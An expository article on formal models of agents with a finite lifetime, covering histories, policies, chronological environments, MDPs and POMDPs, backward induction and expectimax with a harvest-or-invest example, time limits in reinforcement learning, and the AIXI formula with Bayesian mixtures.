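# Formal models of agents with a finite lifetime: histories, rewards, horizons and what the agent is told to value

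## What is a formal agent, and how is its life written down?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives input from them. A formal agent is a mathematical model of this, in which the agent and its environment exchange symbols in rounds. In each round, the agent produces an action, and then the environment produces an observation and a numerical reward. An agent with a finite lifetime stops after a fixed number of rounds. Its usual goal is to make the total reward over those rounds as large as possible on average.

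The mathematics goes back to operations research in the 1950s and still underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. Theorists of ideal agents use an especially simple form. Hutter (2003) set it out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as the first step towards AIXI, his model of an agent that acts as well as possible in an unknown environment with unlimited computing power. He describes this step as sequential decision theory in a new form and claims no originality for it. The form is attractive because it assumes so little. The environment may be a chess opponent or a whole city, and its behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far.

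### Cycles, policies and environments

Hutter numbers the rounds $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and calls them cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent first takes an action $a_k$ and then receives a percept $e_k = (o_k, r_k)$. The observation $o_k$ can be anything from a single bit to a video image; the reward $r_k$ is a real number. (Hutter's own letters are $y_k$ for the action and $x_k$ for the percept.) After $k$ cycles the record of everything so far is the history

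$$h_k = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_k e_k,$$

and $h_0$, the empty history, stands for the moment before the first action.

Two rules together produce this record. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives an action after every possible history, $a_k = \pi(h_{k-1})$, or, if the policy is randomised, a probability $\pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})$ for each action. The environment $\mu$ gives the probability $\mu(e_k \mid h_{k-1} a_k)$ of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. Hutter allows the environment's probabilities to mean either that the world is truly random or that it is deterministic and somebody has incomplete information about it. The formulas are the same in both cases.

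A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write it as a product with two factors per cycle, one from each side:

$$P(h_m \mid \pi, \mu) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\, \mu(e_k \mid h_{k-1} a_k).$$

The lifetime $m$ is the number of the last cycle whose reward counts. At the start of cycle $k$, the rewards still to come are $r_k + \dots + r_m$. The value of the policy at that point is their expected total, given the history, the policy and the environment.

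The horizon is the number of cycles, counting the present one, that the agent takes into account when it chooses. With a fixed lifetime $m$, the horizon at cycle $k$ is $m - k + 1$, so an agent with $m = 10$ considers ten cycles at first and only one at the end. Lifetime and horizon are easy to confuse, and usage varies between papers. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) uses $m$ for a horizon that stays the same length at every cycle. In reports on AI capability tests, "time horizon" refers to the length of a task.

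In this model an agent is only its policy. The definition leaves out the agent's body, its memory limits and the time it needs to think. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, see a similar lack of detail across the whole field as a failing, arguing that the field has standard models of an environment but none of an agent. *AIXIjs* (2017), a guide to a software demonstration of such agents, points out that the model also simplifies by separating the agent from its environment, although any real agent is part of its environment. A policy is enough for working out which actions earn the most reward in $m$ cycles. The separation is harder to defend when the agent's actions can affect the agent itself, for instance by shortening its life.

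The model also doesn't specify where the rewards come from. Hutter puts them on the environment's side because people will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Someone still has to decide what to dictate, and value specification is the task of stating formally what an agent should pursue. In the reward model, this means choosing the number for each $r_k$. Aslanides and colleagues also allow a utility function that scores a history instead.

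### Harvest or invest

A small game shows all of these parts at work. The agent looks after a stock, which starts at 1, and has two actions. "Harvest" pays a reward equal to the current stock and leaves the stock unchanged. "Invest" pays nothing; with probability 0.6 it doubles the stock, and otherwise it leaves the stock unchanged. The agent observes the stock after every action. Here is one possible life with $m = 3$:

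| Cycle | Action | Stock observed afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invest | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | invest | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | harvest | 2 | 2 |

The first investment succeeded and the second failed. Given these three actions, the environment produces these percepts with probability $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 0.24$, and the total reward is 2.

There are three ways to write this life down, each shorter than the one before. The full history is the whole table. The percept history leaves out the actions: (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2). The reward sequence also leaves out the observations: 0, 0, 2. The rewards are enough to calculate the score, but not to reconstruct what happened. If the first investment had failed and the second had succeeded, the rewards would also have been 0, 0, 2.

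Leaving out the actions is much safer when the policy is deterministic, because anyone who knows the policy can recover them from the percept history. The first action, $a_1 = \pi(h_0)$, depends on no earlier percepts or actions. Adding the recorded percept $e_1$ gives the history $h_1 = a_1 e_1$, which determines $a_2 = \pi(h_1)$. Then $a_2$ and $e_2$ give $a_3$, and so on to the end of the life. A deterministic policy can therefore be written as a function of past percepts alone. Hutter shows this in a footnote by substituting the policy into itself, cycle by cycle, which removes its dependence on the agent's own past actions.

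Actions can be left out of the history when the policy is deterministic, because the policy then determines them. If the agent tosses a coin to choose its action, the history generally has to include the action. In harvest-or-invest the action can still be inferred from the reward, since only investing gives zero reward, but most environments don't allow this. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) includes randomised policies in its definition of a policy, so it keeps the actions in the history. It also describes mixed policies, in which the agent draws one deterministic policy at random before the first cycle and follows it for life. When the number of cycles is finite, each mixed policy has an equivalent that randomises as it goes and gives every history the same probability.

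### Why a percept cannot depend on a later action

Hutter requires environments to be chronological, which means that the percept $e_k$ in cycle $k$ may depend on the actions up to and including $a_k$ but not on later ones. The requirement has to be stated because a formula for the probability of a whole string of percepts, given a whole string of actions, could otherwise let $a_5$ influence $e_3$.

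Such a formula can fail when the agent's actions depend on what it sees. For example, in one version of the game, an investment in cycle 1 succeeds exactly when the agent harvests in cycle 2. Suppose the agent's policy is to invest first, then invest again if it sees a stock of 2 and harvest if it sees a stock of 1. If the stock doubled, the agent invests again, so the first investment should have failed. If the stock stayed at 1, the agent harvests, so the investment should have succeeded. No history is therefore consistent with both the policy and the game's rule.

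Veness and colleagues write the requirement as an equation. Let $\mu(e_1 \dots e_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k)$ be the probability of the first $k$ percepts given the first $k$ actions. Then

$$\sum_{e_k} \mu(e_1 \dots e_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k) = \mu(e_1 \dots e_{k-1} \mid a_1 \dots a_{k-1}).$$

The left side adds up the probabilities of all possible outcomes of cycle $k$, which leaves the probability of the earlier percepts. Since $a_k$ does not appear on the right side, it has no effect on those percepts.

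Percepts and later actions may still be correlated. An agent that harvests whenever it sees a stock of 2 creates a strong statistical link between that observation and the next action, but the link comes from the policy. This is why the environment takes actions as inputs and assigns them no probabilities. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states explicitly that the environment alone is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. Defining one also requires a policy.

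### How many lives, how many policies

If an agent has 2 actions and its environment has 4 possible percepts, each cycle can go in $2 \times 4 = 8$ ways. For $m = 3$ there are therefore $8^3 = 512$ complete histories (those that run to the end of the lifetime), and for $m = 10$ there are $8^{10} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$.

Policies are far more numerous than histories, because a policy has to say what the agent would do in every situation it might meet. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, draw a deterministic policy as a tree. The top node holds the first action, one branch leaves it for each thing the agent might perceive, and each branch leads to a node with the next action. With 4 percepts and 3 cycles the tree has $1 + 4 + 16 = 21$ nodes. Each node holds one of 2 actions, so there are $2^{21} = 2{,}097{,}152$ deterministic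 policies. The general formula, which *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) gives for such trees, is

$$|A|^{\,(|E|^m - 1)/(|E| - 1)},$$

with $|A|$ actions and $|E|$ percepts. The lifetime sits in an exponent of an exponent. At $m = 10$ the tree has 349,525 nodes, and the number of policies has more than 105,000 digits.

The number of policies depends on what the agent's history records. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) defines policies on sequences of both actions and observations, and its formula would give $1 + 8 + 64 = 73$ decision points for the same agent and $2^{73}$ policies, roughly $9 \times 10^{21}$. Nearly all of the additional policies are duplicates in practice, because they differ only in what the agent would do after an action that the same policy never takes.

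Harvest-or-invest has far fewer possible histories than these numbers imply, because most combinations of action and percept cannot occur. A harvest has one possible result and an investment has two, so each cycle has three possible continuations. That gives 27 complete histories for $m = 3$ and 59,049 for $m = 10$.

### Histories and states

All 27 of those histories end with a stock of 1, 2, 4 or 8. The stock alone is enough to predict what any further action would do. A summary of a history that is enough for this prediction is called a state, and most of reinforcement learning works with states instead of histories.

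The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling and colleagues define it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function $T(s, a, s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$ that gives the expected immediate reward. The agent always knows which state it is in. Under the Markov property, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so knowing earlier states would not improve the prediction. Harvest-or-invest is an MDP with the stock as its state. For instance, investing from a stock of 2 raises it to 4 with probability 0.6 and leaves it at 2 with probability 0.4.

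Often the agent cannot see the state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation, depending on the action and the state it led to. The world still moves between states, but the agent receives only the observations, so how it summarises its past matters a great deal.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The agent can move east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the wrong way, and a wall leaves the agent where it is. The three ordinary squares look identical, and the agent starts on one of them, each with probability 1/3. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities of being on the four squares, from west to east, become 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If it moves east a second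 time and still does not see the goal, they become 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent now has good reason to turn back west, but an agent that remembers only its latest observation cannot tell this situation from the one after the first move, because the observation is the same.

The list of probabilities is the agent's belief state. To update a belief $b$ after action $a$ and observation $o$, the agent computes for each state $s'$

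$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief state is a sufficient summary: no further detail about past actions and observations would help to predict the present state or to earn more reward. The guarantee depends on "properly computed". The agent needs a correct model of how the world moves and of how observations arise, and an agent with a wrong model can throw away exactly the detail that would have exposed the mistake.

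Even a perfect state does not preserve the full history. An agent that invests successfully and then harvests twice ends its life with a stock of 2 and a total reward of 4. An agent that fails at two investments and succeeds at the third ends with the same stock and no reward. We cannot tell these lives apart from the stock alone. This doesn't matter if only future rewards count, but it does if the goal concerns the whole life, such as never going two cycles without a harvest. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent with a finite lifetime generally chooses very differently in its last cycle than it does with a long life ahead, so the best policy usually depends on the number of remaining cycles as well as the state.

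Conversely, *AIXIjs* observes that any environment becomes Markovian if its state contains enough of the history. Hutter treats each complete history as a state, so he doesn't need to assume that the environment is Markovian, that its rules stay constant over time or that the agent can see everything relevant. But each state then occurs at most once in a lifetime, so the agent can never return to a state and try a different action. Hutter says that ordinary learning algorithms work when the state space is small or when generalisation makes it effectively small, but he sees no obvious universal measure of similarity that would do this for histories.

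Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, think it is realistic to assume that situations never repeat. A reader, for example, can never revisit the state before reading their words. They study agents that learn without end, but the point applies at least as well to a short life. In their model, the environment is an arbitrary function of the history, and a "state" is the agent's own way of sorting histories into groups. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning, uses "state" in the same sense. This differs from an MDP, where the state is a fact about the environment and by definition contains everything relevant to the next step. A grouping of histories is a design decision, and it may well lose something that matters.

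### What has to be finite

Hutter adds four assumptions "to avoid cumbersome convergence and existence considerations": finitely many percepts, finitely many actions, rewards between 0 and some maximum, and a finite $m$.

The assumptions about percepts and rewards ensure that expected rewards are finite. A reward of $2^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, for every whole number $n$ from 1 upwards, has no finite expected value, so an agent that maximises expected reward could not handle it sensibly. Either assumption alone rules this out, though Hutter notes that some results need both. Having finitely many actions guarantees that a best one exists. If the agent could name any number below 1 and receive it as a reward, it could always have named a higher one. Hutter also requires that rewards are never negative, a more technical assumption that he needs for a later version of his agent with limited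 computing time.

The finite lifetime matters most, because without it the sum of rewards can fail to rank policies. Harvesting forever from a stock of 1 yields $1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$, and investing until the stock doubles and then harvesting forever yields $2 + 2 + 2 + \dots$. Both totals are infinite, although the second policy looks plainly better. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, is one way around this. Rewards in harvest-or-invest are also bounded only because $m$ is finite. The largest possible reward is $2^{m-1}$, which follows an unbroken run of successful investments.

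A finite model can still be very large. The agent Hutter considers lives for about $2^{32}$ cycles (some four billion) and has around $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and percept, so it could try only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime. When everything is finite and the environment is known, a best policy exists, and a computer could in principle find it by evaluating every policy. In practice, there are too many policies to do this for all but the shortest lives. Backward induction, which works from the last cycle to the first, finds a best policy without evaluating them all.

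## How does an agent with a fixed lifetime find its best action?

An agent with a fixed lifetime can find its best action by backward induction, which starts from the last cycle. Nothing after that cycle counts, so the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the cycle before, it works out how well it would do from each situation that might come next. For each action, it then adds the reward it expects now to the reward it expects from the situations that might follow, and it picks the action with the highest total. Repeating this step back to cycle 1 gives the best policy for the whole lifetime.

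The method requires the agent to know the environment's probabilities, $\mu$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, says that sequential decision theory formally solves the problem of acting rationally in an uncertain world when these probabilities are known. An agent that doesn't know $\mu$ needs a substitute for it.

### Working backwards

Suppose the agent is about to act in cycle $k$, with history $h_{k-1}$ behind it. The value of a deterministic policy $\pi$ from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$ is the average of the remaining total reward over everything that might happen:

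$$V^{\pi}_{k,m}(h_{k-1}) = \sum_{e_k \dots e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\, \mu(e_k \dots e_m \mid h_{k-1} a_k \dots a_m),$$

where $\pi$ supplies the actions $a_k, \dots, a_m$ as the percepts come in. We write $V^*_{k,m}(h_{k-1})$ for the highest value that any policy can reach from this point. Hutter computes it from the end of the life. After cycle $m$ no more rewards count, so for every complete history

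$$V^*_{m+1,m}(h_m) = 0.$$

Now assume that we already have the best values for cycle $k+1$ onwards. If the agent takes action $a_k$ and percept $e_k$ follows, it gets $r_k$ now and can get at most $V^*_{k+1,m}(h_k)$ later. We don't know which percept will follow, so we average over all of them:

$$V^*_{k,m}(h_{k-1} a_k) = \sum_{e_k} \mu(e_k \mid h_{k-1} a_k)\,\big[\, r_k + V^*_{k+1,m}(h_k) \,\big].$$

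The agent controls its action, so it takes the one for which this average is highest:

$$V^*_{k,m}(h_{k-1}) = \max_{a_k} V^*_{k,m}(h_{k-1} a_k).$$

We can assume the best possible behaviour from cycle $k+1$ onwards because a policy can respond to each history separately, so choosing the best continuation after one percept never restricts the choice after another.

### Harvest or invest, solved

In the game from the previous section, harvesting pays the current stock, and investing pays nothing but doubles the stock with probability 0.6. With a stock of 1, the calculation for $m = 3$ takes three rows:

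| Cycles left | Value of harvesting | Value of investing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | harvest |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 | harvest |
| 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 | invest |

Each row uses the best value from the row above. All rewards are proportional to the stock, so a stock of 2 is worth twice as much as a stock of 1 with the same number of cycles left. The 4 in the last row comes from this doubling.

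We can check the 3.2 by following the policy forwards. The agent invests once and then harvests twice. If the investment succeeds, the two harvests yield 2 + 2 = 4, and if it fails, they yield 1 + 1 = 2. The average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2.

Longer lives follow the same pattern. Let $v_n$ be the best value of a stock of 1 with $n$ cycles left. Harvesting gives $1 + v_{n-1}$. Investing gives $0.6 \times 2v_{n-1} + 0.4 \times v_{n-1} = 1.6\,v_{n-1}$, which is better whenever $v_{n-1}$ is above 5/3. Since $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 2$, investing first becomes worthwhile with three cycles left, and it stays worthwhile for any longer life because $v_n$ only grows with $n$. For $m \geq 3$, the agent therefore invests until two cycles remain and then harvests twice. Its expected total is

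$$V^*_{1,m} = 2 \times 1.6^{\,m-2}.$$

For $m = 10$ this is about 85.9. An agent that considered only its next reward would harvest every time and end with 10. The best policy earns 85.9 on average, but it has about a 5% chance of earning less than 10, because six or more of its eight investments may fail.

### Why the maxima and sums alternate

If we substitute the recursion into itself until nothing is left to substitute, we get the agent's next action in one formula:

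$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\, \mu(e_k \dots e_m \mid h_{k-1} a_k \dots a_m).$$

This is the expectimax formula. Each "max" is a choice by the agent, and each "sum" is an average over what the environment might do. They appear in the order of events, which determines what the agent knows when it makes each choice.

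Changing the order of the maxima and sums can give the wrong value. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin in cycle 1 and shows it to the agent, who earns 1 in cycle 2 for naming the side that came up. The correct value is 1. If we moved both maxima to the front, the agent would have to choose both actions before seeing the coin, and the value would drop to 0.5. Suppose instead that the agent has to name the side in cycle 1, before the toss. The correct value is then 0.5, but putting the sum in front of the maximum would give 1, because the formula would let the agent choose after seeing the coin.

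The first mistake does no harm in harvest-or-invest, because the best policy there ignores the stock. An agent that wrote down "invest, harvest, harvest" before it started would lose no reward. In most environments, an agent that fixed its actions in advance would lose some.

### The same stock at different ages

With a stock of 1, the agent should invest if three cycles are left but harvest if two are left. The best policy therefore depends on the number of cycles left as well as the stock.

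Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a policy that changes over the agent's life. The agent first takes the best action for $h$ remaining steps, then the best action for $h-1$, and so on down to 1. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same method, divides the best policy into a long phase with a constant rule and a phase near the end in which the rule changes with time. In harvest-or-invest, the rule is "invest" until the final two cycles.

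A policy that depends on the full history can determine the current cycle from the history's length. A deterministic agent that acts on the stock alone lacks this information and can only choose a target, invest until the stock reaches it, and harvest from then on. For $m = 3$, the best target is the starting stock of 1, which earns 3, compared with 3.2 when the agent can use the full history. For $m = 10$, the best target is 32, which earns about 65.9 on average, compared with 85.9.

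### Learning agents without a clock

In practice, a reinforcement learning program usually learns from many short lives, called episodes, and the designer often cuts each one off after a fixed number of steps. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the programs often were not told how much time was left. Specialists in optimal control had long known that an agent needs this information when a task has a fixed end, but the designers of popular reinforcement learning benchmarks had largely overlooked this.

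Pardo and colleagues' simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second is a trap that gives a reward of -1 in every later step. An agent with a clock learns to stay until the final step and then jump. Pardo and colleagues say that without a clock, the best the agent can do is never jump. This is right for lives of three or more steps. In a life of two steps, however, an agent that tosses a fair coin each time to decide whether to jump earns 0.25 on average, which is more than the 0 it would earn by never jumping but less than the 1 it could earn with a clock.

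In another of their examples, a driver is stuck behind a slow queue of cars and is rewarded only for reaching the exit in time. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash, which ends the episode, with probability 0.1. We can use backward induction to find the best action one place before the exit, assuming the car stays where it is if it neither advances nor crashes. With one step left, overtaking is better (0.8 against 0.5). With two steps left, staying in the queue first is slightly better, because it succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, against 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking. The learning agent with a clock adjusted its risk-taking to the remaining time in this way. Agents without a clock settled on different fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous actions, depending on how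 training happened to start.

A missing clock can also do harm when the best policy doesn't need one. Pardo and colleagues put an agent on a small grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. The agent without a clock learned to head for the nearest goal even from squares too far away to reach it in time, so it took penalties for moves that could never earn a reward. The cause is bootstrapping, in which a learning program updates its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next. Without a clock, the program used the same estimate for a square whether or not any time remained, so the value of the goals spread back to squares from which they were out of reach.

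In their main experiment, Pardo and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, to train agents on 19 simulated robot-control tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps. They compared standard PPO with a version that also received the remaining time as a number between −1 and 1, and ran both with the same 10 random seeds. The agents that received the remaining time learned better and more stably on several tasks. When later rewards counted slightly less than earlier ones, the standard agents often kept up at first and then stopped improving. This tended to happen once they were good enough to reach the time limit regularly, because the same situation then led to very different total rewards. When all rewards counted equally, the standard agents' performance often collapsed.

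The clock also changed what the agents did. In a task that rewards a one-legged robot for hopping forwards, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which the researchers call a "photo finish". It gained some distance and fell, but the fall no longer mattered. When all rewards counted equally, the standard agent learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

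Whether the photo finish is good behaviour depends on the task. If the time limit exists only to make training easier and the robot should later hop indefinitely, the agent shouldn't plan for the end. For this case, Pardo and colleagues left out the clock and had the program add its estimate of future rewards at the cut-off, as if the episode had continued. The robot then hopped for at least a million steps, although it had trained on episodes of only 200.

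It is less clear how much these details matter in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the difference between a real end and a cut-off the most consequential implementation detail. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained over 250,000 agents on five robot-control tasks to compare many design choices, and found that special treatment of cut-offs made no visible difference. They think this is probably because their episodes were long (1,000 steps). Their result concerns how a program learns from a cut-off, so we can infer little from it about giving the agent a clock. But Pardo and colleagues also expect agents to cope without a clock when they rarely reach the time limit, or when something they observe, such as the distance covered, reveals the time.

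Software has since made the distinction explicit. Gym, the standard library of test environments, used to return a single "done" signal at the end of an episode. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, citing Pardo and colleagues, explains why the maintainers split this signal into "terminated" for a real end and "truncated" for a cut-off. In July 2022 the maintainers checked the top four search results for tutorials on a well-known learning algorithm, and only one handled the difference correctly. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, also returns two signals. The Farama Foundation's current documentation, *Handling Time Limits*, requires the observation to include the remaining time whenever a fixed end is part of the task.

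*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing car. If the race really ends after the last lap, it doesn't matter if the car crosses the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. If the end is only a cut-off, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on, which is slower but safer.

### Choosing a whole policy at once

The recursion chooses one action at a time. Hutter also defines the best agent by comparing entire policies, in what he calls the functional form. A function $q$ describes one completely determined way for the environment to behave: given any sequence of actions, it returns the percepts that would follow. The environment is then a probability $\mu(q)$ for each such function, and the best policy is the one with the highest average total reward:

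$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_q \mu(q)\, V^{\pi q}_{1,m}.$$

In harvest-or-invest with $m = 3$, each $q$ specifies in advance whether an investment would succeed in each of the three cycles. There are eight such functions. The best policy again invests once and harvests twice, for an average of 3.2. The order of operations matters here too, because picking the best policy separately for each $q$ and then averaging would give 3.6. The agent would then invest in cycle 1 only when the investment was going to succeed.

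To connect the two forms, Hutter adds up the probabilities of all functions that agree with a given record:

$$\mu(e_1 \dots e_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1 \dots a_k) = e_1 \dots e_k} \mu(q).$$

For example, one life in the previous section consisted of a successful investment, a failed one and a harvest. Two of the eight functions agree with it, and they differ only in whether an investment in cycle 3 would have worked. Their probabilities, 0.144 and 0.096, add up to the 0.24 that we found by multiplying cycle by cycle.

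Hutter's theorem states that the two forms then produce the same actions. The reason is the same one that justified the recursion. If the best whole policy acted badly after some history that could occur, we could raise its average by replacing its behaviour after that history alone, so it wouldn't have been the best. A policy that is best at the start therefore also remains best later, as long as $m$ stays fixed. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which presents an earlier version of the theory, Hutter calls the functional form more elegant and uses it for theoretical results, including those on an agent with limited computing time. He prefers the step-by-step form for explicit calculations.

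### Bellman's equation and the cost of a longer life

For a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees a state that contains everything relevant to the future, the recursion becomes

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big], \qquad V_0(s) = 0,$$

where $n$ is the number of cycles left. This is Bellman's equation for a finite life. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) describes the algorithm that Bellman based on it in 1957, value iteration, as solving a life of one stage, then a life of two stages, and so on. The table for harvest-or-invest did exactly this.

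Hutter's recursion has the same form as Bellman's equation, with the complete history as the state. Bellman's method saves work by calculating a state's value once and reusing it whenever the state recurs. Complete histories never recur, so most of this benefit is lost. Hutter therefore finds the unfolded formula more natural than a recursion that only looks like Bellman's.

With 2 actions, 4 percepts and $m = 10$, expectimax has to examine all of the roughly one billion complete histories, though this is still far less work than comparing all policies one by one. In harvest-or-invest, a ten-cycle life contains 29,524 histories after which the agent might have to act. But at cycle $k$ the stock can take only $k$ different values, so a table organised by stock and cycle needs only $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$ entries.

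A good summary of the history helps even when the agent is uncertain about some of the odds. Kaelbling and colleagues consider a gambler who has a fixed number of pulls on several slot machines and doesn't know how likely each is to pay out. The gambler only has to keep a tally of wins and losses for each machine, and can fill in a table of values backwards from the point where no pulls are left. They say the computation grows exponentially with the number of pulls. This seems too pessimistic for a fixed number of machines. With two machines, there are 1,001 possible tallies for up to 10 pulls and about 4.6 million for up to 100, so the number of tallies grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of pulls.

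When the number of states is fixed, the work grows only in proportion to $m$. This can still be slow for a very long life, because a lifetime of a billion cycles takes only 30 binary digits to write down but a billion rounds of calculation to solve. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) showed that no shortcut like the harvest-or-invest formula works in general. Finding a best policy for a lifetime written in binary is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. The proof settled a question that had been open since 1987.

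A longer life also requires more data if the agent has to estimate the environment from samples. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes an agent that does this when the environment's rules may differ from one step to the next. The agent estimates the rules, then computes a decision rule for each step by backward induction from the last step. For a given accuracy, the number of samples it needs grows with the fourth power of the lifetime, and no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

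### Independent episodes

Hutter considers environments in which the agent's cycles are divided into episodes, each with its own probabilities that depend only on what happens within that episode. The probability of the whole life is then the product of the episodes' probabilities. He shows that the best action depends only on the current episode, so the agent can ignore earlier and later ones.

Suppose that harvest-or-invest restarts with a stock of 1 every three cycles. An agent with $m = 300$ then plays 100 separate episodes. It should invest once and harvest twice in each, for an expected total of $100 \times 3.2 = 320$, and it can plan its entire life with a calculation that covers 27 histories. The agent only needs to look ahead to the end of the current episode, so its exact lifetime matters only if it cuts the last episode short. With $m = 299$, for example, the last episode has two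 cycles, and the agent should harvest in both.

The condition fails if the agent can carry even part of its stock into the next game, because it then has a reason to invest late in the current one. The boundaries between games also have to be fixed in advance. Hutter's example of repeated chess games works if every game takes up the same number of cycles. If a new game begins as soon as the last one ends, a quick win leaves time for more games, so an agent with a fixed lifetime has to weigh how quickly it can win against how likely it is to win.

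## What does "optimal" mean when the environment is unknown?

An agent that doesn't know its environment's probabilities can't simply look for the best policy, because a policy that earns a lot in one environment may earn nothing in another. The usual approach, which is Bayesian, is to give each candidate environment a weight and choose the policy with the highest weighted average reward. Hutter's AIXI does this for every environment that a computer program could produce, and Hutter claimed there were strong arguments that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed that a suitable choice of weights can make any behaviour optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime.

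### A weighted list of environments

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the list of candidates, and let each candidate $\nu$ have a positive weight $w_\nu$, its prior probability. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average

$$\xi(e_1 \dots e_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(e_1 \dots e_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k).$$

Veness and colleagues prove that such a mixture is also an environment, so the agent can replace $\mu$ with $\xi$ and plan as before.

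Learning needs no extra machinery. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each candidate after the history $h_k$ is

$$w_\nu(h_k) = w_\nu\, \frac{\nu(e_1 \dots e_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k)}{\xi(e_1 \dots e_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k)}.$$

Suppose an agent in harvest-or-invest doesn't know whether investments succeed with probability 0.6 or 0.1, and gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. It expects its first investment to succeed with probability 0.35. If that investment fails, the weight on 0.6 drops to 0.2/0.65, or about 0.31, and the agent expects the next investment to succeed with probability of about 0.25.

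If the true environment $\mu$ is on the list, the mixture soon predicts well. Veness and colleagues show that the expected total squared error of its predictions never exceeds $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, however many cycles pass. This bound is 0.69 if $\mu$ has a weight of one half and only 13.8 if its weight is one in a million. It covers only predictions for the actions the agent takes. So, as Leike and Hutter point out, the agent learns what its own behaviour is worth, but generally not what other actions would have earned.

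### The AIXI formula

For a lifetime $m$, AIXI's action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The alternating maxima and sums are the expectimax calculation from the previous section. The only new part is the last sum, which replaces the known probability $\mu$.

In this sum, $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each $q$ is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. The sum includes only programs whose output matches both the percepts already received and the imagined future ones.

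The length of the program in bits is $\ell(q)$, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the chance that $\ell(q)$ tosses of a fair coin would spell it out. A program 10 bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. AIXI therefore favours simple explanations of its history without ruling out complicated ones. Turning these weights into proper conditional probabilities would require dividing them by the total weight of all programs that fit the past. This total is the same for every action, so the division would not change which action AIXI chooses.

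Although each program is deterministic, the formula also covers random environments. Veness and colleagues give an equivalent form in which each probabilistic environment $\nu$ has weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The bound on the prediction errors then becomes $K(\mu) \ln 2$. Some programs eventually stop printing percepts, so this prior also gives weight to the possibility that the agent's life ends early.

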